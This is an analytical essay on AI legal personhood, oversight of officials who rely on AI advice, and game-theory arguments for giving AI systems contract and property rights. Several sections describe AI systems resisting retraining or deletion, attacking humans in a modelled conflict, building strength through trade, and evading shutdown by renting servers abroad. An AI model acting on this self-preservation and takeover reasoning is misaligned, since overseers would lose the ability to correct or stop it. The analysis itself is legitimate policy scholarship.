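There are serious arguments on the other side. Hundreds of town halls may use the same model and make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a bad human adviser misleads one office. The company that supplies the model can change it overnight, and may have its own interests in the government's decisions. Chatbots also tend to agree with the person asking, which is dangerous in an adviser to powerful people.

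People who rely on AI may also lose skill. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one growth in 28 percent of patients before the clinics introduced AI to help detect growths, and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. If officials similarly lose the ability to judge drainage contracts, they will not be able to tell when the AI's advice is bad.

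Publishing an AI system's advice could make officials more likely to defer to it. If a decision turns out to be wrong, an official who followed the advice can point to the published answer, but one who rejected it looks reckless. An official could reduce this pressure by writing down her own view before she asks the AI system, then publishing it with the advice. On balance, publishing the advice is better than the likely alternative of officials using the same chatbots without telling anyone.

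### Telling a decision-maker from a figurehead

How an official works is better evidence of whether they are a human proxy for an AI system than their signature, which shows little.

The time a person spends on each decision is the easiest thing to measure. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were not deciding individual cases.

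The official also needs information that does not come from the AI system. A procurement officer who sees only the system's ranking of five bids can check whether it is coherent, but not whether it is accurate. She needs the bids themselves and enough expertise to understand them. Independent information and the expertise to use it were probably the Wisconsin judge's main advantage.

The human also needs the power to refuse what the software proposes. European regulators' guidance on the GDPR requires the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not explained what qualifications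 the employees had. Formal authority can also be worthless if using it takes too much effort. An employee who must write two pages to reject the software's proposal, but can accept it with one click, will learn to accept it.

The last test is whether the official ever refuses. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group.

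A low rate of refusal does not prove that the clerks were figureheads, because the system might nearly always have been right. But suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of cases, independently of one another, and an official approves 500 cases in a row. We would expect about ten mistakes among them, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 24,000, so she has almost certainly approved some bad decisions.

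Usually nobody knows the true error rate, but an employer can plant errors and count how many the official catches. Airports do this with security staff by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Planted errors are also harder to game than a count of refusals, since an official could reach a respectable refusal rate by rejecting one case in twenty at random without reading any of them.

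Albania could apply all of these tests to Diella once the system starts assessing tenders. The government would have to publish how long officials spend on each assessment, which documents they open, how often they overturn the result, and how many planted errors they find. Rama's promise that losing bidders can check every page by hand would then be a stronger safeguard, provided that someone with the power to change the award has to respond to the bidders' findings.

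## Would contract and property rights for AI systems make people safer?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems a few rights would protect people. This differs from the usual reasons for giving AI systems legal standing, which are convenience and what the systems deserve. Salib and Goldstein would let highly capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully damage them, as companies already can. Their argument depends only on how AI systems behave, so it applies whether or not the systems have feelings.

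The argument for these rights concerns AI systems that match people at most paid work and can carry out long plans, but could not be sure of winning a fight against humanity. People can switch off weaker systems, and a system strong enough to overpower everyone might have little reason to care about the law.

### Why each side would strike first

Under current law an AI system is its owner's property. Suppose a company has a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent. A system with an 80 percent overlap would be much more valuable, so the company will want to retrain or delete the one it has. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Police and governments would back the owner, so the system would also have a reason to treat people in general as opponents.

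Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI systems. Each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting a system down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans. The numbers measure how well each side does.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
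| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if they ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.

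Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects the assumptions that a winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. In an assurance game, for example, each side prefers peace as long as it trusts the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test of a remedy, but doesn't show that such a conflict is likely.

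### How trade changes the game

A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there would be no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on small, ordinary contracts. For instance, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

An ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's example, the buyer and seller each get a payoff of 3 if the sale goes through and 1 if it doesn't. If the buyer takes the goods without paying, or the seller takes the money without delivering, the one who cheats gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Neither can trust the other, so they don't trade. A court solves this by making whoever cheats pay damages and legal costs. This reduces the payoff from cheating to 2, so both do better by keeping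 the bargain.

Trade can continue after each sale, while an attack ends the game. At a gain of 3 per sale, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 sales, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

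Peace is now an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to keep trading does best by trading too. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contract rights improve the situation by turning the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but peace still depends on each side trusting the other to keep trading.

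The right to make contracts would be of little use to an AI system without the rights to own property and to sue people who deliberately damaged it. If it couldn't own property, its owner could take whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted bad terms. Salib and Goldstein compare this to Portugal under the Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Anyone who had lent a victim money lost it too, so foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese.

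### Goals, patience and courts

The argument assumes that AI systems have goals that last from one deal to the next. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models hid their aims or resisted attempts to change them. The experiments are evidence that models have goals within a test, but trade over many years would require goals that stay the same across millions of separate conversations. If a system wants whatever its latest user asks for, it has no interests of its own that a contract could serve.

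An AI system must also care enough about future trade. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. They say that with discounting, it would generally just take more rounds for trade to become the better choice. This is true only if the discounting is mild.

Suppose there is a chance *q* after each sale that trade stops for good, perhaps because a legislature repeals the rights or a company replaces the system. The expected total from trading is 3/*q*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06 percent. If *q* is 0.1 percent, trade is worth 3,000 on average, and attacking an opponent who wants to trade yields more.

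The limit of 0.06 percent per sale allows about a 20 percent chance that trade ends within a year if there is one sale a day, but only about 3 percent if there is one a week. Larger gains from each sale would make the condition easier to meet. The argument therefore works best if trade is very profitable compared with what an attacker could seize, and if the AI system expects to be around to benefit. A model that its developer plans to delete in six months would lose little if trade ended.

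Finally, an AI system must expect judges to enforce its contracts against people and legislators to leave its rights alone. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would preserve these rights for AI systems because humans profit from them. That is plausible for people who buy from AI systems, but less so for voters who lose their jobs to them. An AI system that knew this might reasonably doubt that its property was safe.

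### Would an AI system use its money to prepare for a fight?

An AI system with money could rent computers and hire people. If its goals still conflicted with ours, decades of peaceful trade might make it strong enough to win a war it would have lost at the start. The model leaves this out, and its reward for attacking stays at 5,000 however long the two sides have traded, although a richer world would give an attacker more to seize.

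One reply is that trade also makes people richer, so they could spend more on defence. Another is that a system with property has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties can't deter a system that already expects its owner to delete it, because nothing worse can happen to it. A fine might deter a system that has savings and plans for them. They therefore see basic private rights as a precondition for regulating such systems directly, for example by limiting what the systems may buy.

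These replies are sound if the two sides gain strength at a similar rate, as they do in the model, where each sale gives both sides the same amount. But a system that can copy itself and work all night may reinvest its earnings much faster than people can.

Salib and Goldstein discuss a related danger, the "Thucydides Trap", in which a strong power attacks a rising one before the rising one overtakes it. They think trade that benefits both sides avoids the trap. But they suggest the trap may have caused the First World War, among other wars, and Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914.

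They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade tends to help. But the people in these studies could not copy themselves, and neither side expected to become vastly more capable than the other.

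### What would people have left to sell?

Trade keeps the peace only while people can offer something AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein think people could do so for much longer than many expect. People might remain better at some tasks. Even if they don't, they might keep a comparative advantage, meaning they give up less than an AI system does by spending time on a task.

Say an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs. It could also do paperwork in one hour that would take a person ten. If it pays the person $300 to do the paperwork, it gains $700, because doing the paperwork would take an hour away from drug design.

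This depends on computing power being scarce. If the system could run a second copy of itself for $50 an hour, and the copy could do in one hour the paperwork that takes the person ten, the person could charge no more than $50 for those ten hours. Comparative advantage means people can sell their work at some price, but that price may be too low to live on.

It also does not show that trading with people is better for an AI system than taking what they have. People use land and electricity that the system could use. If these were worth more to the system than anything people sell, it could gain more by attacking people than by trading with them, even if trade were profitable.

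If both sides knew when trade would end, the peace could collapse long before then. Each would plan to attack on the last day, which would give both a reason to attack the day before, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result needs a game with no fixed end. The peace is less fragile if nobody knows the date, but the chance that trade will end soon rises as AI systems improve.

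In one analogy, people are like the small fish that safely enter the mouths of larger fish to clean them. The larger fish tolerates this because it can't clean its own teeth. A highly capable AI system, however, might build a machine to do the work it would otherwise need people to do. Contract rights therefore seem more likely to keep the peace temporarily than permanently, although people could use that time to learn how to build safer systems.

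### Would the rights spread?

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that giving AI systems almost any right starts a slide towards a "rights monster" that leaves humans powerless. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI.

The two authors expect the pressure to keep growing because AI systems seem human, are becoming more capable and are spreading through society, and because more people are concerned about AI welfare. They also fear that a legislature could grant legal personhood through a company without thinking it through. They cite Delaware's proposal, which would give an AI agent rights like a company's "in practice". In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) predicts that individuals, companies and AI systems themselves will all push for legal personhood.

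The example is weaker than they suggest because, under Delaware's June draft, the company holds the rights and its owner can replace the AI agent at any time. But their point about practice has some merit if the owner never checks what the agent does.

Corporate history gives them better support. American companies began with little more than the power to own property, make contracts and go to court. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that they also have a constitutional right to spend money on political speech.

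AI companies are already making similar claims about chatbots. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe the Florida case over a boy's suicide, in which the company behind Character.AI argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge did not accept this argument. OpenAI has since used a free-speech defence in a similar case, and xAI told a court in Colorado that the output of its chatbot Grok is protected speech.

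In these cases the companies rely on their own rights or their users' rights, not the chatbots'. Still, the cases show that a company will argue for a wider right if that protects it from liability. If an AI system became a legal person, its developer would have a reason to argue that it also had a right to free speech.

Granting AI systems contract and property rights would not inevitably lead to further rights. Companies have had legal rights for several centuries and still can't vote in national elections or marry. Legislatures can grant the parts of legal personhood separately, and Salib and Goldstein's argument supports a right only if it makes people safer. But once the rights exist, nobody has to follow that reasoning, and a lawyer who wanted more rights for an AI system could cite the ones it already had.

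A legislature could set one clear limit by refusing any right that multiplies when a system copies itself. Voting is such a right, because a million copies with a vote each could decide an election. Contract and property rights are less dangerous in this respect, because copying a system adds no money to a bank account that the copies share.

Hoel and Aguirre would require human control over every AI system, a register of AI systems, and decisions that people can read in court. Salib and Goldstein could accept the last two, but under full human control an AI system could not use its earnings for its own goals, and those earnings give it a reason to keep the peace. The A-corp that Salib and Goldstein later proposed with Yonathan Arbel is closer to what Hoel and Aguirre want, because its human owners are registered. But if those owners take all the profit, the AI system still has no reason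 to keep the peace.

### Could people still switch the system off?

A more immediate worry is that rights would stop people from shutting down a dangerous system. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called granting rights a huge mistake for this reason. Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark argued against robot rights at Davos in January 2026. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman published a warning about "model welfare" that September.

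In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Heather Alexander, who works on citizenship and human rights law, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, reply that American law could accommodate both rights and an off-switch. They don't want rights for current systems and don't argue for building systems that would deserve them. They present their proposal as a "Plan B" in case a ban on such systems fails or is never adopted.

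In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) see no off-switch problem for AI-run companies, because a state can dissolve a company. They base this on a distinction between two kinds of legal person. The law creates companies and so can abolish them, but it only recognises human beings, who would exist anyway.

Dissolving a company is harder than this suggests. In 1819 the US Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite a college's charter as it pleased. States have since reserved the power to change charters, but they generally still need legal grounds to close a particular company. Dissolving a company also doesn't switch off the software that ran it, so a law on AI-run companies would need to give officials separate power to do that.

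An AI system recognised as something like a natural person is the harder case. Alexander and Simon assume that it would have a right to continue existing, much like a human right to life. Their solution depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. Engineers can suspend a system by stopping it and saving its current state and its weights (the numbers that training produced), and can restart it later.

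| | Suspension | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the system | It stops, and engineers keep its weights and state | Engineers destroy it |
| Right at stake | Liberty | Continued existence |
| Nearest human equivalent | Quarantine or detention | The death penalty |
| When the law might allow it | At once in an emergency, with a review afterwards | After a trial for a grave crime, if at all |

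Courts already let governments restrict a person's liberty to protect others, for instance by quarantining someone or committing a dangerous person to a psychiatric hospital. The government must follow fair procedures, a legal requirement called due process. American courts decide which procedures are required by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest.

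Alexander and Simon describe how this might work for an AI system:

1. A monitoring system that has no rights itself detects signs of danger and suspends the AI system at once.
2. A board of humans and AI systems reviews the case. A representative whom the AI system chose in advance speaks for it.
3. The board either restarts the system or keeps it suspended.
4. Further reviews follow at fixed intervals, and the government has to justify each extension.

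The board might also order retraining, although they admit that forcibly changing a system's values would be controversial. They also expect disputes over suspending a system because of a prediction. American law sometimes allows detention on that basis, for example when a state keeps a sex offender confined after his sentence because he is likely to offend again.

This procedure resolves much of the legal worry, because officials could stop the system before holding a hearing. It would still make permanent solutions harder. Alexander and Simon concede that each dangerous system that officials could suspend but not delete would still pose some risk. Someone might steal the stored copy, or a review board might restart the system too early.

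The procedure covers only dangerous systems, but companies mostly shut systems down because they cost too much or a better one is available. If a harmless system had a right to liberty, its owner might have to keep paying to run it. Alexander and Simon mention a possible right to the energy an AI system needs, but do not endorse it. Without a rule on who pays, the right would be either very expensive or nearly meaningless.

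Property rights could make an off-switch harder to use in another way. A system with its own money could rent servers from several companies in different countries, so the company that built it would no longer control all the computers it ran on. A legislature could require everyone who rents out large amounts of computing power to obey suspension orders, but it could not easily bind companies abroad.

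### Would a promise not to delete be enough?

Alexander and Simon also argue that a guarantee against deletion could make a system more willing to accept suspension, because it would lose less. Salib and Goldstein doubt that rights of this kind would prevent conflict without trade. They model such rights as a transfer of value from humans to AI systems. In one version, humans exploit the AI systems but treat them less harshly, which gives the AI systems a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI systems obey because rebelling would get them only 1,000.

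This peace is fragile. If attacking an opponent who doesn't fight back brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. Humans would have to give the AI systems 1,000 to make obedience as good for them as rebellion. That would leave humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI systems alone. Salib and Goldstein also think humans would be tempted to break a promise that costs them money, and that AI systems would know this.

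But some protections, such as storing an AI system, might cost people very little and still be worth a lot to the system. Suppose storage costs humans 100 and is worth 1,100 to the AI systems. In the version with 3,999, humans would keep 3,899 and the AI systems would get 1,100, so neither side would have a reason to act differently. Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

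But a stored system can't pursue its goals, so storage is valuable to it only if it has a realistic chance of running again. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that indefinite suspension would be little better than deletion. The regular reviews are therefore essential to their proposal.

### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead propose in *Law-Following AI* to impose legal duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them any rights. Companies would have to design the agents to obey important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would serve its user but refuse illegal orders, such as an order to hack a political opponent's email.

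This proposal doesn't rely on deterrence, so Salib and Goldstein's objection that penalties can't deter a system facing deletion doesn't defeat it. The agent refuses because of how its developers trained it, and regulators can stop a company from using an agent that fails the tests.

The proposal depends on that training working. If developers could reliably make AI systems obey the law, the systems would also let their lawful owners switch them off, and the conflict in Salib and Goldstein's game would hardly arise. Their argument is about systems whose training has failed. A duty to obey the law does not protect people from a system that ignores it, although testing for obedience might reveal the problem before anyone uses the system.

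If AI systems have legal duties but no rights, injured people also have nobody new to sue. And even an agent that obeys every law can do harm, for example by buying up a town's housing.

Under Roman law, a slave could not own property but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*, which his master set aside for him. Chesterman notes that some scholars have proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems. A developer could let a system spend part of its earnings on its own projects without making it a legal person. But a Roman master could take the fund back at any time. If a developer could do the same, the AI system would have little reason to count on future trade. A legislature could fix this by requiring the money to be held in a trust that the developer can't take money back from, with a human trustee who could refuse dangerous purchases.

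Starting with duties is safer than starting with property rights. Duties are useful even if no AI system ever has lasting goals of its own, and a legislature could relax them if they proved too strict. Property rights would be much harder to reverse, because taking back AI systems' earnings would confirm that the systems could not trust people to keep a bargain.

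## What exactly would the legal person be, and must it be conscious?

A legislature that gives AI systems a right or a duty has to specify which entity holds it. This is easy with a human being, who has one body and one life, and with a company, which has an entry in a public register. It is much harder with an AI model, whose weights are a file. A developer can run thousands of copies of that file at once in several countries, and can also edit it, merge it with another model or replace it overnight.

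### Weights, copies, agents and register entries

Suppose the AI agent that rents out twelve flats signs a two-year contract with a plumbing firm. Three months later, the developer updates the model. Then one copy of the model, which answers the tenants' messages, cheats a tenant out of her deposit. At least four things could be the legal person that signed the contract.

| Candidate | A copy signs the contract | The developer updates the model | One copy cheats a tenant |
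|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every copy in the world has signed | The person that signed may no longer exist | Every copy is at fault |
| One running copy | Only that copy has signed | New copies owe the plumbers nothing | Only that copy is at fault, and it may already have stopped |
| An agent with its own memory and accounts | The agent owes the money and can pay it | The agent continues, perhaps with different behaviour | The agent pays, and other agents on the same model carry on |
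| A registered entity | The entity owes the money, whichever copy signs | The contract continues | The entity pays, and a court can order it to change models |

Treating the weights as the person leads to absurd results. If the plumbing firm also uses the same model to negotiate, the model has made a contract with itself, which ordinary law does not allow. If the person is the exact set of numbers, a trivial edit would cancel the debt. Blaming the weights for the fraud makes more sense, because a flaw in them will probably show up in other copies. But the model can be withdrawn or its developer sued for that flaw without making the weights a person.

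A single running copy may last only as long as a conversation. Hoel notes in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) that AI companies have proposed that one context window, the text a model works with at a given time, could count as a moral patient (a being with moral status). Even if they are right, a copy that exists only for a twenty-minute conversation can't fulfill a two-year contract.

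Leibo and colleagues choose the agent as the candidate for legal personhood, by which they mean a long-running system that remembers past dealings and adapts to them, rather than the model underneath. Their test is "addressability", meaning that others can identify the system, communicate with it and make it face consequences. A human is addressable through a body, a name and identity papers, and a company through its registration and office. An AI agent could also have a registration, or a cryptographic identity that it proves with a secret key.

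But memories and keys are also files, so if somebody duplicates the agent, both copies will remember signing the plumbing contract and have the password to the account. The law would need a rule about which copy owes the money, and a public register is the obvious place to record the answer.

If the legal person is a registered entity, nobody has to decide what the AI system is. Suppliers know whom to bill, and the entity has a home country even if the model runs on servers in several. Delaware's draft bill takes this approach. But the entity could switch to a competitor's model and remain the same legal person, so its rights would not protect the model it had dropped. A registered entity is therefore the best candidate if the aim is to have someone to pay and sue, but the wrong one for protecting an AI system for its own sake.

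### Splitting and merging

Alexander and Simon treat lasting identity as a condition of the stronger, human-like kind of personhood, following a tradition that goes back at least to the philosopher John Locke. Blame and punishment require someone who is still the same person as the wrongdoer, and a promise requires someone who will still be there when it falls due.

A chatbot's persona can show consistent traits across many copies, but Alexander and Simon don't think that is enough. They expect identity to be easier to certify in some robots, such as one that stores its long-term memory and does all of its thinking on its own hardware, does no thinking for any other system, and cannot be backed up. Few companies would want to sell such a robot, because if it were destroyed, the customer would lose everything it had learned.

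In *Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines "fission-fusion monsters", AI persons that can divide and merge at will. A debtor with this ability could split in two, give one half the debts and the other the money, and let the half with the debts go bankrupt.

Companies have also split to isolate liabilities. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law to divide a subsidiary and put its liability for talc products into a new company, which promptly filed for bankruptcy. An appeals court threw out the bankruptcy in 2023 because the new company was not in financial distress. Judges can therefore deal with some kinds of splitting, but that case involved one division, on a known date, documented by lawyers, whereas an AI system could split and merge a thousand times in an afternoon.

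### An AI trustee and an AI slave

A legislature that knows which thing could be a person still has to decide whether to make it one. The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum set out much of the later debate in a 1992 article built on two thought experiments.

The first is about whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. Solum starts with a human trustee who uses a program to pick investments. The human does less and less, until someone setting up a trust decides to leave him out, perhaps to save his fees or because a program is less likely to embezzle.

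Solum considers two main objections to an AI system serving as a trustee. One is that it could not take responsibility, since it has no money to pay for a mistake and may not mind being punished. He answers that it could carry insurance. The other is that a trustee needs judgment, for instance when a beneficiary falls ill and the trust document doesn't say what to do. Solum treats this as a question about competence, so a system that can handle the problems a particular trust raises could be its trustee.

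His second case is an AI system that claims constitutional rights, such as the right not to be a slave. Competence isn't enough to support that claim. Critics might say that only humans can have such rights, that the machine lacks something essential such as a soul, consciousness or feelings, or that its maker should own it. Solum didn't think any of these objections settled the matter in advance. He thought people would have good reason to treat an AI system as a person if it behaved like one in daily life and cognitive scientists found that the processes behind its behaviour were reasonably similar to those of a human mind.

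This answer depends on a view of the mind that not everyone shares. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, quotes Solum's remark that cognitive science assumes that human intelligence is "computational". Ehrett contrasts this with the view of the theologian David Bentley Hart, who thinks it is a fallacy to suppose that enough small improvements in computing could add up to self-awareness.

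Solum's first condition has also become easier to meet, but we learn little when a system meets it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so we would expect the models to sound like people whatever their internal processes. His test now depends mostly on the second condition, which concerns those processes.

According to the essay *Tool or Colleague?*, Solum rejected companies as a basis for his case because a company's rights still seemed to him to depend on the rights and property of human beings.

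### Is personhood useful, deserved or just agreed?

Chesterman agrees with Solum about companies. Legal theorists have described a company as shorthand for agreements between its members, as a creation of the state, or as a real thing with interests of its own. Chesterman objects that a company is a group of humans, so people can ultimately trace its decisions to somebody, whereas even an AI system's makers may not understand its actions. A new kind of legal person could therefore hide the humans responsible. He would instead require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside for potential harm.

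The trustee case concerns instrumental reasons for legal personality, while the slavery case concerns inherent reasons, meaning what the entity deserves. In discussing inherent reasons, Chesterman warns against the "android fallacy" of crediting a machine with moral agency because it behaves sociably. He concludes that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and all should hold off for now.

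Leibo and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for what an entity deserves. As pragmatists, they ask whether a description is useful, not whether it captures a thing's true nature. In their view, societies have always made and remade the idea of a person to solve problems, so there is no hidden fact about AI systems for scientists to find. They model their approach on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property. She and a colleague showed that communities split ownership into separate rights, so that someone may use land but not sell it.

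Each problem would then get its own bundle of rights and duties. An AI agent that has outlived its owner might need duties, so that a court can act against it. Leibo and colleagues also imagine a family that spends decades talking to an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. Her great-grandchildren might come to regard it as an ancestor, as the Whanganui Māori regard their river, and feel they owe it care. A legislature could protect it for their sake without giving it a bank account or deciding whether it has feelings.

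The pragmatist view that a person is whatever a community recognises as one is the most practical of the approaches, and it explains the legal personhood of companies and ships better than its rivals do. It is less convincing about slavery, because a pragmatist cannot easily say that a slave-owning society got the facts wrong when it treated people as property. A pragmatist can still condemn slavery and argue for better norms, but the slaves had a claim to be recognised as persons before anyone in power agreed with them. An AI system might one day have such a claim before anyone in power accepts it.

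For now, public opinion is fairly clearly against legal personhood for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

### Object, fictional person or non-fictional person

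Alexander and colleagues doubt that the law can keep assembling new bundles. They judge each option by coherence, meaning whether a legal system's rules fit together without contradiction. They think legislators and judges ultimately have to choose among three classifications, and that hybrids will produce more contradictions.

The law could keep treating every AI system as an object. Alexander and colleagues think this is adequate for the systems of 2025, but they expect it to become inadequate for advanced humanlike robots, because owners will want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and nobody can do those things with an object. One court might refuse and another might invent an exception, so people's rights would differ from place to place.

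"Fictional person" is another name for a juristic person, such as a company. Under this option, a certified group of humans would hold rights and duties connected with the AI system and could sue on its behalf. A man could leave his house to "Robot Ltd" and know that its directors would look after his robot companion. The arrangement resembles the one for New Zealand's river, where Alexander and colleagues say the legal person is really an organisation and not the water. But the directors' interests may differ from the robot's, and the state could abolish the company. Alexander and colleagues conclude that this option would solve some problems only temporarily and would create others.

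The remaining option is to recognise some AI systems as non-fictional persons, a category that now contains only human beings. They would have rights that a government can't simply withdraw, such as freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer this option for at least some advanced future systems, because family law, property and basic rights would then fit together.

It is also the option where a mistake would do the most damage. Nobody could own or sell such systems, so the companies that build them would lose their product. Officials would also have to identify each system. The United Nations says legal identity begins when a birth is registered, with its date and place, and ends with a death certificate. An AI system's birth might be the end of its training, the first time it ran or the day it got its own memory. A death certificate would mean little if someone could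 restore the system from a backup.

| Classification | What it would do well | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Keep humans responsible | Strained rulings if people treat robots as spouses or heirs |
| Fictional person | Provide someone to sue and to hold property | Protection that depends on a group of humans and on the state |
| Non-fictional person | Protect the AI system itself | Owners lose their property, and the law must count and identify persons |

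Alexander and colleagues also reject the lesson that Leibo and colleagues draw from ships. Suing an object lets a court rule on everyone's claims to it, including those of absent or unknown owners. The American court that heard *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828 did not hold the wine responsible for anything. So a court could "arrest" an AI agent's software without treating the agent as a person, which makes the remedy easier to adopt.

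They seem too pessimistic about hybrids, though. Coherence matters, but the law has long let pets benefit from trusts and given companies free speech but no vote. Their warning is stronger for rights such as life and freedom from slavery, which mean little if an owner can still sell the system or a legislature can revoke the rights.

### A swarm instead of a mind

Hoel and Aguirre accept the division between human-like and company-like persons, and argue that present AI systems do not qualify as the human-like kind. They say human rights and protections rest on the fact that people are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given how they are built, though they don't rule a system out for being made of silicon. They add that even if these networks were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong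 kind for a person, a problem that grows as AI systems become more like swarms.

Consciousness also raises the problem of identity. A person's rights belong to one lasting subject, who can enjoy tomorrow the property she kept today. If an AI system has experience, that experience might belong to a single conversation, to something even briefer, or to a group of agents that pass messages to each other. None of these fits easily into the role of a rights holder.

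Human beings don't always fit the description either. The British musician Clive Wearing lost the ability to form lasting memories after an illness in 1985, and his awareness reaches back less than a minute. He is still a legal person, as are newborn babies and patients in comas, because the law protects every human being without testing for consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre could answer that Wearing, unlike a thousand copies, is still one conscious being in one body. That is a fair reply about unity, but his case counts against making memory a condition of legal personhood.

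Hoel's argument that current networks aren't conscious relies partly on an imaginary, astronomically large lookup table that stores a reply to every possible message. The table would behave as intelligently as a chatbot, but it would only match each message to an entry and return the stored reply. Some theories explain consciousness by a system's inner workings, and the table has almost none. Theories based only on behaviour imply that the table is conscious, and Hoel thinks such theories are untestable, trivial, absurd or contrary to what scientists already know.

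Unlike a lookup table, a real language model does a great deal of internal processing, and two systems can give the same answers while working very differently. One could also imagine a table of everything a person might say in the next hour. Hoel replied in an earlier paper that people differ because they keep learning, while a language model's weights stay fixed after training. That is true at present, but the argument would be much weaker if developers built models that update their own weights as they work.

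### Estimates from 1 to 80 percent

Researchers have proposed hundreds of theories of consciousness, and Hoel himself says the field has not agreed on one. Some models combine many theories into a single estimate, but Hoel reports that the latest model's estimate ranges from 1 percent to 80 percent, depending on the assumptions.

Experiments have not settled much either. He cites a September 2026 preprint claiming that language models have an internal "pain axis" and act to relieve it. Another team reported problems with the evidence that pain drove the behaviour. A revised version of the preprint appeared 11 days after the original, with a new title and a different interpretation.

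AI companies publicly disagree about whether current systems might be conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, repeated in November that there is no evidence that they are, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). Anthropic treats the question as open, and its "constitution" for its model Claude describes Claude's consciousness as uncertain. Suleyman objects that Anthropic trains Claude on this document, and Claude then produces passages about its inner life. He is right that such passages are poor evidence, but denials from a model trained to deny having feelings would be equally poor evidence.

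The book manuscript *AI and Consciousness* suggests that advanced AI systems might or might not be as richly conscious as people within five to thirty years. It takes the view that experts don't know which and that society won't find out in time.

### Persons without consciousness

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that an AI system need not be conscious to have legal status, because companies, trusts and states have it and none of them is conscious. Legal personhood helps to assign liability, keep assets together and make long contracts possible, none of which requires feelings.

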